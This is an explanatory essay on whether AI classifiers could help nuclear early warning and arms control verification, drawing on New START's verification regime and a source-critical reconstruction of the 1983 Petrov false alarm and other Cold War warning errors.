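# AI for Arms Control Verification and Nuclear Early Warning, and the Lessons of the 1983 Petrov Incident

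## Missile warning, treaty verification and the case for using AI in both

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack before the warheads land. Arms control verification means checking whether a state is keeping to the weapons limits it accepted in a treaty. People have minutes to assess a warning and months to verify compliance, but both tasks require them to judge what another country is doing from ambiguous sensor data. Artificial intelligence is good at sorting sensor data, so some analysts think it could make nuclear war less likely, while others expect it to do the opposite. The debate is unsettled, but *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as already racing to build AI tools into their conventional forces and their nuclear command and control. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a US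 research and advocacy group.

### Warning of an attack

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to shore takes far less. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the exhaust in the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn, and ground radars detect the warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Staff in a command centre compare the satellite and radar data, judge whether an attack is under way, and pass their assessment to whoever can order a launch. Neighbouring countries have less time to do all this. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of India and Pakistan, where short flight times add to the pressure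 to respond immediately to a perceived attack.

A leader's options after a warning depend on how the country plans to retaliate. Launching on warning means firing back on sensor evidence alone, before any warhead has exploded. Launching under attack, in the strict sense, means waiting for firmer proof, such as the first nuclear explosions on home soil, and firing while the rest of the attack is still on its way. American officials often use the term more loosely for any launch before most of the incoming warheads land, so it can overlap with launching on warning. Riding out an attack means absorbing all of it, then retaliating with whatever forces survive.

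Riding out an apparent attack is the safest choice if the warning is wrong, but it risks the heaviest losses if the attack is real. Missiles in silos sit at fixed, known places, so a leader who waits may lose most of them. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a country that trusts its submarines can wait with less risk. The United States and Russia have both kept the option of launching early, with missiles ready to launch within minutes.

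The drawback of that option is that it depends entirely on the sensors. No one can recall a ballistic missile. A leader who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and the other side will retaliate. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. Chernavskikh and Palayer list a malfunction in early warning among the possible triggers of unintended nuclear escalation. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack and may be weighing whether to strike first. Strategic stability is the specialist term for the opposite condition, in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons.

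### Checking a treaty

Arms control treaties are designed to produce that condition by capping what each side deploys. A cap helps only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it, and verification is meant to provide that knowledge early enough to act on. Verification also discourages cheating, since a government that expects to be caught has less reason to try.

States verify arms control treaties in two main ways. The first is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. A state can use them without the other side's permission, and treaties protect them by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's. The SALT II agreement of 1979 relied largely on them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. They work well for large objects that are hard to hide, such as missile silos, submarines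 in port and bombers on an airfield, but poorly for anything under a cover. For example, one missile can carry several warheads beneath its nose cone, and a satellite cannot count them. To check what satellites cannot see, states have used the second method, on-site inspection, in which one country sends a team to the other's base.

A verification system can fail by missing a violation or by reporting one that never took place. When cheating goes undetected, the cheater gains a military edge while the honest side plans its forces around false numbers. A false accusation means the accused state gained nothing by complying, and it may lead the accuser to build more weapons or leave the treaty, giving the accused a real build-up to respond to. A lack of information can do similar damage. The Federation of American Scientists expects the loss of agreed information-sharing to increase mistrust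 and push military planners towards worst-case assumptions.

### New START, 2011 to 2026

The last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces was New START, signed in April 2010 and in force from 5 February 2011. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out its terms. From February 2018, each side could have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Each side was also limited to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large stock of empty launchers for a sudden expansion. The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found nothing to count.

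To verify New START, the United States and Russia combined several sources of information. They exchanged databases of their forces twice a year and, in between, notified each other when missiles and launchers moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so American satellite analysts knew when to look. By 2020 the two countries had exchanged 19,852 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

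Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Eight, called Type Two, were for places holding only non-deployed systems. The other ten, called Type One, were for working missile, submarine and bomber bases, and they let inspectors check how many warheads were hidden under a missile's nose cone. The hosts first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile, the hosts opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. One missile is a small sample, but the hosts could not know in advance which one the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

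The SIPRI yearbook for 2021 records that the two governments stopped these inspections by mutual decision in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after each had made only two of its 18 for the year. The inspections never resumed. Two sources date the halt too late. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Russia had made no inspection "since at least June 2022", and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* connects the halt with Russia's suspension of the treaty in February 2023. The June 2022 date appears to come from a misreading of the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), which gives that month as the point from which the United States was ready to host Russian inspectors again. According to the same fact sheet, Russia last gave notice that it meant to send a team on 25 February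 2020.

Talks on restarting inspections began in mid-2021 and failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access to the United States. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notifications, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response.

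The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows the effect on American knowledge. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. It could not certify compliance, however, because it could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit for part of the year. Satellites and other national means of monitoring were enough to rule out a large violation, but without declarations and inspections the United States could not determine whether there had been a small one. Even if Russia had stayed within the limit, it had no agreed way left to prove it.

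New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep observing its central limits for another year if Washington did the same. The United States gave no formal reply, and on the day of expiry Donald Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Six days later Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). This is a political promise without inspections or data exchange. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

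No negotiations have replaced New START. In October the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said contact on arms control was limited to occasional meetings on the margins of other events (RIA Novosti, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Some older and narrower arrangements exist outside New START, but none of them limits weapons. They include agreements of 1988 and 1989 to give notice of missile launches and major exercises, which the United States was still honouring in mid-2023. New START never covered warheads in storage, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates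 that each country could load hundreds more onto the missiles and bombers it already has.

### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

Much of the AI on offer for warning and verification is some form of classifier: a program that assigns a signal or an image to a category after learning from examples. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 satellite pictures of parking spaces at an air base, and 50 of the spaces hold a bomber. The classifier gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, higher when the picture looks more like the bombers in its training examples. The analyst chooses a threshold, and the program reports a bomber wherever the score is above it. A report of a bomber where there is none is a false alarm, or false positive. A bomber that the program fails to report is a miss, or false negative. With invented but plausible numbers, two settings of the same program might compare like this:

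| Threshold | Bombers found | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 of 50 | 3 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 40 of 50 | 10 | 4 |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but more than triples the misses. The right setting depends on which error does more harm. To reduce both errors at once, the analyst needs better pictures or a classifier whose scores for bombers and empty spaces overlap less.

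Missile warning has the same structure, but the evidence is flashes of infrared light rather than parking spaces. Missing an attack could leave a country without the forces it meant to retaliate with, and a false alarm could lead it to start a war by mistake. Operators cannot simply choose a cautious threshold, because reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other.

### The stabilising claim

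Marion Messmer, who works on international security at the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the hopeful case for AI in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025). She notes that leaders in a nuclear crisis have very little time and are under great stress. Early warning draws on many different sensors, and an AI model can find patterns in their output faster than a person can and take in more of the data. Messmer writes that AI in early warning "could decrease risks by allowing leaders more time to make decisions" and to calm the crisis. She thinks this extra time, if it materialises, could greatly reduce the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wanted. She adds more briefly that AI might help to verify treaties.

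The most ambitious case for AI is that it would reduce false alarms, allow more time for decisions and make verification more reliable. Each claim needs separate evidence, because any one could be true without the others. For example, a faster system with the same error rate would produce false alarms sooner but just as often.

Messmer treats false positives as one way AI could make matters worse, because people struggle to see how a neural network (a program that learns its own patterns from data) reached its answer, and hardly any data from real nuclear crises exist to train one on. She does not promise fewer false alarms. The case for expecting fewer rests on the better classifier described above. A program that combined infrared, radar, weather and the angle of the sun might recognise a harmless signal that would look like a launch in the data from any one sensor. It would have to do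 so without missing more real launches; otherwise its makers would only have raised the threshold for an alarm.

Messmer's main argument is that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Detection and assessment take up part of the half hour, and if AI shortened them, a leader could use the minutes saved to wait for radar to confirm a satellite's report, or to telephone the other side. But Kimball expects AI to reduce the time for human judgement, and Chernavskikh and Palayer see a similar risk, because armed forces tend to want speed in order to act sooner.

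The conditions for using AI are easiest to meet in verification. An analyst who gets a doubtful report of an extra bomber can wait for the next satellite pass, ask a colleague or raise it with the other government, and an error causes embarrassment more often than deaths. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using AI to help detect, classify and count nuclear bombers in optical and radar images. In 2024, though, American doubts about Russia concerned warheads on missiles, which software cannot count unless the images show them. To count them from orbit, the Federation proposes that each side expose its missiles to the other's satellites at agreed times, an example of what it calls cooperative technical means.

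## The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer south-west of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it had reported four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he believed the alarm was false, and no missile arrived. People who argue about AI in early warning cite this incident because software first identified a patch of infrared light as a missile, and a person then rejected that judgement.

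The evidence only partly supports the familiar version of the story. Hardly any Soviet documents about the night are public, so historians depend on Petrov's interviews, the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defence units at the time, and a few semi-official Russian histories. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who runs the independent Russian Nuclear Forces Project, compares these accounts with Soviet procedures for using nuclear weapons and concludes that the danger was smaller than most tellings suggest.

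### The satellites and their view of Montana

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Their elongated orbits took about twelve hours and carried them low over the southern hemisphere and very high over the northern one. From near the top of its orbit, above northern Europe, a satellite viewed the American missile fields across the Arctic, almost at the edge of the Earth's disc. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that one satellite had this view for about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore needed at least four satellites, and the full design had nine.

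The Soviet designers chose this grazing view partly to avoid false alarms. A satellite looking straight down sees sunlight reflected from clouds and snow, and in infrared a bright reflection can resemble a rocket's flame. Seen from the side, a climbing missile soon stands out against black space. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe a second advantage. They believe the sensors admitted only a narrow band of infrared, near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in missile exhaust glow strongly. The same gases in cold air absorb sunlight at those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected towards a satellite at a shallow angle crosses so much air that most of it should be absorbed.

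At the shorter wavelength, the same air also hid a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 km, and at the longer one until it had reached 30 to 40 km, so the designers accepted a detection delay of roughly a minute after launch.

Each satellite sent its data in real time to the control centre, Serpukhov-15, where software searched the signal for launches. Smaller wide-angle telescopes on the same satellite gave the operators a picture they could examine themselves.

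Oko was new and had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The Soviet military accepted the system for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. It launched two more satellites in the spring and summer of 1983, but one had stopped working by mid-August and the other never reached its proper orbit.

Accounts differ on how many satellites were working that night. An article by Forden, Podvig and others counts nine. Podvig's 2002 launch list leaves seven, and he dates the first time nine worked together to June 1987. His later count is the better one because it is more detailed and he co-wrote the earlier article. That article also seems to be wrong about the orbit's height. It puts the highest point at roughly 32,000 km, but a satellite on that orbit would circle the Earth in under ten hours. Podvig's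 later figure of 39,700 km fits the twelve-hour orbit that both works describe.

### From sunlight to a missile warning

Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the satellite, Cosmos 1382, probably saw. It was on watch near the top of its orbit, with Europe in darkness below. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of land-based missiles, was at the far edge of its view. From the satellite's position, the sun was directly behind the base.

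Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one place, and the satellite's viewing angle normally kept sunlight out of its sensor. Close to the autumn equinox, though, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds acted like a mirror and sent a concentrated beam towards the sensor. Because the clouds were high, the light also missed the dense lower air that would normally have absorbed it. As one cloud after another reflected the sunlight, the computer counted five launches in succession.

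The cloud is the weakest part of this reconstruction. Anyone with the orbital data can calculate where the sun and the satellite were, but the article cites no weather record for Montana and calls its explanation a guess. According to Votintsev's memoirs, which Podvig cites, the official inquiry blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The two explanations are compatible, because such software could have mistaken reflected sunlight for a missile. Later writers have tended to omit the uncertainty. A Chatham House case study presents the reflection as established, and Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* does the same for Cosmos 1382's role.

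The first alarm in the control centre indicated a single launch. A few minutes later the computer had counted several, enough to raise the alert to "missile attack". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They then looked at the satellite picture, which did not show a launch. Petrov reported to the headquarters above him that he judged the alarm to be false.

That sequence is Podvig's, and Chatham House's account differs in part. In that account, Petrov compared the warning with readings from other Oko satellites, which agreed with it, and poor weather prevented any visual check. The weather matters because the absence of a visible missile is evidence against an attack only if the view is clear. Agreement between satellites would also be hard to explain if reflections from clouds caused the alarm, because a mirror reflection travels in one direction and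 should not reach two satellites far apart. Podvig's version fits the physics better, but nobody has published a control centre log that would settle the question.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that five missiles were too few for an American first strike. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, because its purpose would be to destroy Soviet forces before they could respond. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". All five also appeared to come from one base, which made little sense for a first strike. Although relations with the United States were very bad, Petrov thought an attack without a preceding crisis unlikely.

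He also distrusted the system, with good reason. He was an engineer, and by Chatham House's account he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which increased his doubts because he did not think such a high rating could be justified under those conditions. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

Some accounts, including those in Physics Today and Russia Matters, say Petrov also judged the alarm false because ground radars had detected nothing. This can have carried little weight in the first few minutes. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of a half-hour flight, so they could not have detected even a real attack until about 15 minutes after launch. Podvig leaves radar out of his list of the reasons behind Petrov's report, which suggests that the lack of radar detections confirmed a judgement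 Petrov had already made.

Petrov was still unsure when he had to decide. In The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he recalls being "only 50/50". At even odds, his choice of what to report would have depended partly on which mistake he thought would be worse.

### How close it came to war

In the popular account, Petrov alone kept the computer's alert from leading to a Soviet launch. The Arms Control Association repeats a version in which he defied military protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Sweeney (2022) also writes that he decided not to notify his superiors, in a newspaper retelling titled *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Forden, writing without co-authors, attributes the same claim to Petrov.

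Podvig disagrees on the central point, arguing that the alarm did not need Petrov to pass it on. The system sent it automatically to the headquarters of the early warning army, and it appears to have continued through the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military. Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. Forden and his co-authors had already thought this possible in 2000, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. On this evidence Petrov disobeyed no one, because his post required him to judge whether a warning was real and tell his superiors, and he did both. The claim that he "refused to pass the alert" probably began as a loose description of his refusal to confirm it.

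Petrov's decision still took courage. Nobody could confirm it for another quarter of an hour, and it contradicted a system whose designers were proud that computers, rather than people, made the assessment.

Podvig thinks that if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or stayed silent, his superiors would probably still have recognised it as false. Officers at several higher headquarters would have examined it, and they too knew that the system was unreliable. Alarms had reached the General Staff before without leading to any launch, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real.

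If they had not, the most serious step open to them was what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet communications could not physically carry a launch order to the missiles. The preliminary command, which needed the approval of the country's leaders, would have switched on the channels needed to send one. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders considered whether to fire. Because the five reported missiles did not exist, there would have been no explosions, and after about half an hour it would have been clear that the alarm was false.

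The first reason to think the danger was greater is that, by 1983, senior figures in the Soviet intelligence services, military and Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018), and by 1983 he led the country. On 1 September, Soviet forces had mistaken a South Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

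Bruce Blair, an American nuclear command specialist and former missile launch officer, believed that the whole Soviet system, not just its leaders, was by then primed to expect an attack and retaliate quickly. He called the false alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov well, thought that if Petrov had declared the warning valid, it could have persuaded the leadership to attack before the Americans did.

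The disagreement is about whether frightened leaders would have followed their own procedures. Podvig has the better evidence about what those procedures were, but he concedes that Soviet forces could technically have launched on warning, although their plans did not rely on it. His finding that nobody prepared to act is also weaker than it sounds, because he calls the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent". Blair and Kalugin knew the mood in Moscow, but neither identified an order or a meeting that brought a launch closer that night. For what Kalugin feared to happen, the leaders would also have had to keep believing in an attack after the missiles failed to arrive, or abandon their usual caution within half an hour.

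Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, because several other safeguards would also have had to fail. He may have prevented a preliminary command. Podvig says the threshold for issuing one was not especially high, because it was not an order to launch. Issuing one would still have removed a physical barrier to firing at a very tense time. More worryingly, Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake if the same reflection had produced hundreds of apparent launches. So many launches would have taken away Petrov's best argument and the most obvious reason for anyone above him to doubt the warning.

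### How the story became public

Accounts also differ on when the incident was disclosed. Podvig's references show that Votintsev's memoirs appeared in a Russian military history journal in 1993, but some accounts say that he first revealed the incident in 1998. The later date is probably given because the story became widely known outside Russia only at the end of the decade, when the BBC and the Washington Post interviewed Petrov. One semi-official Russian history puts the alarm itself in July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

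Petrov received no decoration. He recalled that his superiors praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. He believed the investigators wanted to blame the operator so nobody would have to admit the system had entered service too early. In a 2004 interview he said that rewarding him would have meant punishing someone else, above all the well-funded scientists who built the system.

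### A second angle

Forden and his co-authors observe that a year after the alarm, the Soviet Union began to keep an extra warning satellite over the Atlantic. It was in geostationary orbit, circling the Earth once a day and so staying above the same point on the equator. This let it watch the American missile fields from a different direction.

Comparing two widely spaced satellites helps because hot exhaust radiates in all directions, so both should see a real missile once it has risen into view. A mirror-like reflection of sunlight goes one way, and a satellite somewhere else will usually miss it. If only one satellite reports a launch, the operators have a reason to suspect sunlight.

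Suppose, with invented numbers, that reflections cause each satellite to raise a false alarm on one night in 100, independently of the other. Both would then do so on the same night only once in 10,000 nights. But if each also misses 5% of real launches, again independently, requiring both to detect a launch would miss nearly 10% of them (1 − 0.95²). The second satellite is most useful if operators treat disagreement as a reason to look again rather than as proof that nothing happened. Its position matters more than the quality of its sensor, because two excellent satellites side by side would see the same reflection.

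The satellite over the Atlantic was the same model as the others and no better at rejecting sunlight. Podvig notes that direct sun and cloud reflections could dazzle it too. It is also unclear whether the 1983 alarm was the reason for deploying it. Forden and his co-authors inferred the connection from the timing, since the first such satellite, Cosmos 1546, reached its post in May 1984. But Podvig's 2002 paper shows that in 1981 the Soviet Union had already registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates satellite orbits and frequencies. The Soviet Union originally planned to start using the position in 1982. The alarm may have added urgency to a project that was already late.

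The designers had also considered reflections before 1983. Podvig explains that a major reason for planning nine orbits was to let several satellites watch the same area, so that the sun would be unlikely to blind them all. With seven satellites working, more than one had the missile fields in view for most of the day. The published accounts do not establish whether a second satellite was watching Malmstrom when the alarm sounded, or what its data showed. That information would explain much about why the protection failed.

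### Would a trained classifier have rejected the reflection?

In 1983, Oko's software already classified signals as launches or non-launches, though as far as anyone has reported, it followed rules written by programmers. No published experiment has tested a trained classifier on the 1983 data, so any estimate of how one would have performed has to start from what it could have learned by then.

A classifier trained on the system's data would have had few examples to learn from. Until early 1981 the satellites flew about 30 degrees further west and could not see the operational missile bases. Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches from Vandenberg in California. The examples of real missiles would therefore have been mostly single test flights from the Pacific coast, with no attacks and no launches from Montana. Examples of harmless light would also have been scarce. Cosmos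 1382 had been in orbit for only one earlier autumn equinox, and Forden suggests that the alignment may have been the first of its kind since the system entered service.

A distribution shift is a gap between a program's training examples and the data it receives in use. It is dangerous because an ordinary classifier has no category for things absent from its training examples, and scores them by their resemblance to those examples. A sudden bright point above a missile base, in the infrared band the designers had chosen for missile exhaust, looks much more like a launch than like ordinary cloud. A classifier trained in 1983 would quite possibly have given a high score to the same mistaken conclusion.

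Engineers could add a third label, "unfamiliar", for signals unlike anything in the training set. That might well have caught the reflection. But a real attack would be unfamiliar too, since no country has ever recorded one. A program that dismissed every unfamiliar signal could dismiss a real attack, so engineers could use the label only to send signals to a person for review.

The case for a program that used more of the physics is stronger. A missile climbs and moves across the picture until its engines burn out, while a reflection stays with its cloud and fades as the sun and the satellite move. A classifier that followed each bright point for a minute or two and used the sun's position would have had a fair chance of telling them apart. But engineers who had foreseen the alignment could have written a rule, without machine learning, to flag any launch report from a spot where the satellite,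 the missile field and the sun lined up. The general problem of reflections was known, but the 1983 system apparently lacked a test for this extreme case.

Learning from data would help more with a repeat of the same false alarm. Forden and his co-authors report that Russia later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events, and that by 2000 it had more than 15 years of recordings of natural phenomena to use in designing future systems. A classifier trained on those recordings could probably reject the reflection that triggered the 1983 alarm. Its success would be little evidence that it could handle a kind of signal nobody had recorded.

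Some of Petrov's knowledge of strategy would be easy to write down. Chatham House points out that programmers could make a warning system account for the number of incoming missiles, but doubts that they could anticipate every situation. A rule that treated five missiles as a probable error would have given the right answer in 1983. But it would also discount an accidental launch or a small strike on the leadership in Moscow, and an enemy who learned of the rule could keep the first wave below its limit. If there had been hundreds of reflections instead of five, the rule would have supported the false alarm.

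A present-day language model could go further than a fixed rule and readily produce the argument that a first strike of five missiles makes no sense. But testing one on the Petrov case would prove little, because the case and its outcome appear often in such models' training data. A fair test would need invented incidents, including some in which that argument gives the wrong answer.

Petrov's distrust of the system would have been the hardest part of his decision for a program to reproduce. It came from weeks spent fixing the computer and from knowing how new the satellites were, and the infrared signal contained no information about either. Engineers could have written a program to give less weight to an unproven sensor. But the organisation that had just declared Oko ready for service would first have had to admit that Oko was not ready, and Petrov believed the organisation was unwilling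 to admit this even after the alarm.

A learned classifier would also have made the mistake harder to investigate. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on Podvig's website, shares Messmer's concern that people cannot normally follow how an AI system reaches its conclusions. The Soviet inquiry could examine the program's rules and reportedly found where they had gone wrong.

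## How often warning systems err and what a better detector would change

The Soviet military took the 1983 alarm unusually seriously, but warning centres on both sides routinely dealt with false indications. No Soviet count is public. The United States released figures for some years around 1980, and they are still the best evidence of how often a working system reports a possible attack when there is none.

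### The American record, 1977 to 1984

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, assessed warnings from satellites and radars. After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat to North America was possible, a threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered precautions to help American forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

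*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly totals of 43 to 255 missile display conferences for 1977 to 1983, or 999 in all. There were six threat assessment conferences in the same period, two in each of three years and none in the other four.

Those totals leave out most display conferences. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 1,544 routine ones. In the first half of 1980, there were 69 about possible threats and 2,159 routine ones. Since 78 is also one of the yearly totals in Barrett and colleagues' list, their range of 43 to 255 must cover only the possibly threatening cases. The routine conferences dealt with harmless detections or changes to the sensors. Foreign missile launches also routinely led to display conferences, according to Air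 & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

Writers on accidental war often cite a much larger figure, 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, traces it to a 1986 newsletter from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, and adds that more than 5% needed a second look. Five per cent of 20,784 is 1,039, just above the 999 possibly threatening cases of the first seven years, so the figures are consistent once 1984 is included. The remaining 95% or so were probably routine, and "false indications of attack" is a misleading name for them. The American system had about 140 ambiguous detections a year, and on average fewer than one a year led to a threat assessment conference.

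NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so nobody outside the military can say whether newer sensors have improved the record.

### What caused the known alarms

Some alarms began when a sensor detected something real but harmless. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon tracked a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, was on the conference call at four in the morning. He wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three west coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence". He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's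 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The sunlight that probably caused the 1983 alarm belongs in the same group. Better signal classification could prevent many such alarms, because the moon, a falling rocket body and a bright cloud all move differently from a climbing missile.

Other alarms came from test or training data in a live system. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a Soviet radar site in the Far East. To show off the system, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. Podvig reports that the simulated missiles, supposedly from China, set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The early warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 a Soviet computer treated an American missile's path, which had been stored for calibration,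 as a real attack.

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a huge Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president. Early reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, and Forden and colleagues repeat a version of this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story a distortion, reporting that NORAD was using the software to test its computers and that its commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. In another test, an operator's mistake led a satellite ground station in Australia to send test data as real data, according to a declassified memo posted by the Archive.

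A better classifier would not have prevented these alarms, because engineers design simulated attacks to look like real ones, and a more accurate classifier should report an attack with more confidence. The remedy is to keep test data away from live displays. NORAD opened a separate test centre in September 1980.

Equipment failures also caused false alarms. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's assessments into messages for other command posts. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later NORAD ran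 the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again. Better signal classification would not have helped here either, because the error arose after NORAD had analysed the data. NORAD's repairs included an automatic check that each outgoing message matched its input.

The best-known story from this period has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom reported a false alarm. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and a chip inserting 2s would produce a number like 2,200. But Kimball gives the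 cause as simulation software in the live system, which caused the November alarm.

Finally, sensors have detected real rockets that looked threatening. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the early track of one missile produced a "fan" of possible destinations that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Better tracking might have narrowed the fan sooner.

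On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues explain why a Russian radar could mistake it for an American Trident submarine missile. When the rocket came into the radar's view, a burnt-out stage was trailing behind it much as a Trident's first stage would. The rocket then shed its nose cone at a similar height and speed to a Trident. It was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the American Great Plains would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion on that route could have blinded the radar to a larger attack. Russian satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields.

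Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a communications terminal, to confer with military leaders. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Yeltsin had been directly involved. Podvig, who co-wrote that article, now doubts that anyone activated the briefcase. No informed, disinterested source has confirmed that it was activated, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin saw a demonstration of the terminal the day after the launch.

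A classifier can distinguish two rockets only if the sensor records a difference between them, and this radar recorded very little difference. Norway's advance notice of the launch would have helped the radar's operators more than a better classifier, but it probably never reached them.

Better processing of sensor data might have prevented the October 1979 and March 1980 threat assessment conferences, two of the four held in those years. It would not have prevented the two alarms that appeared to show the largest attacks. A better classifier would mainly reduce everyday ambiguous detections, which officers were already resolving at the lowest level.

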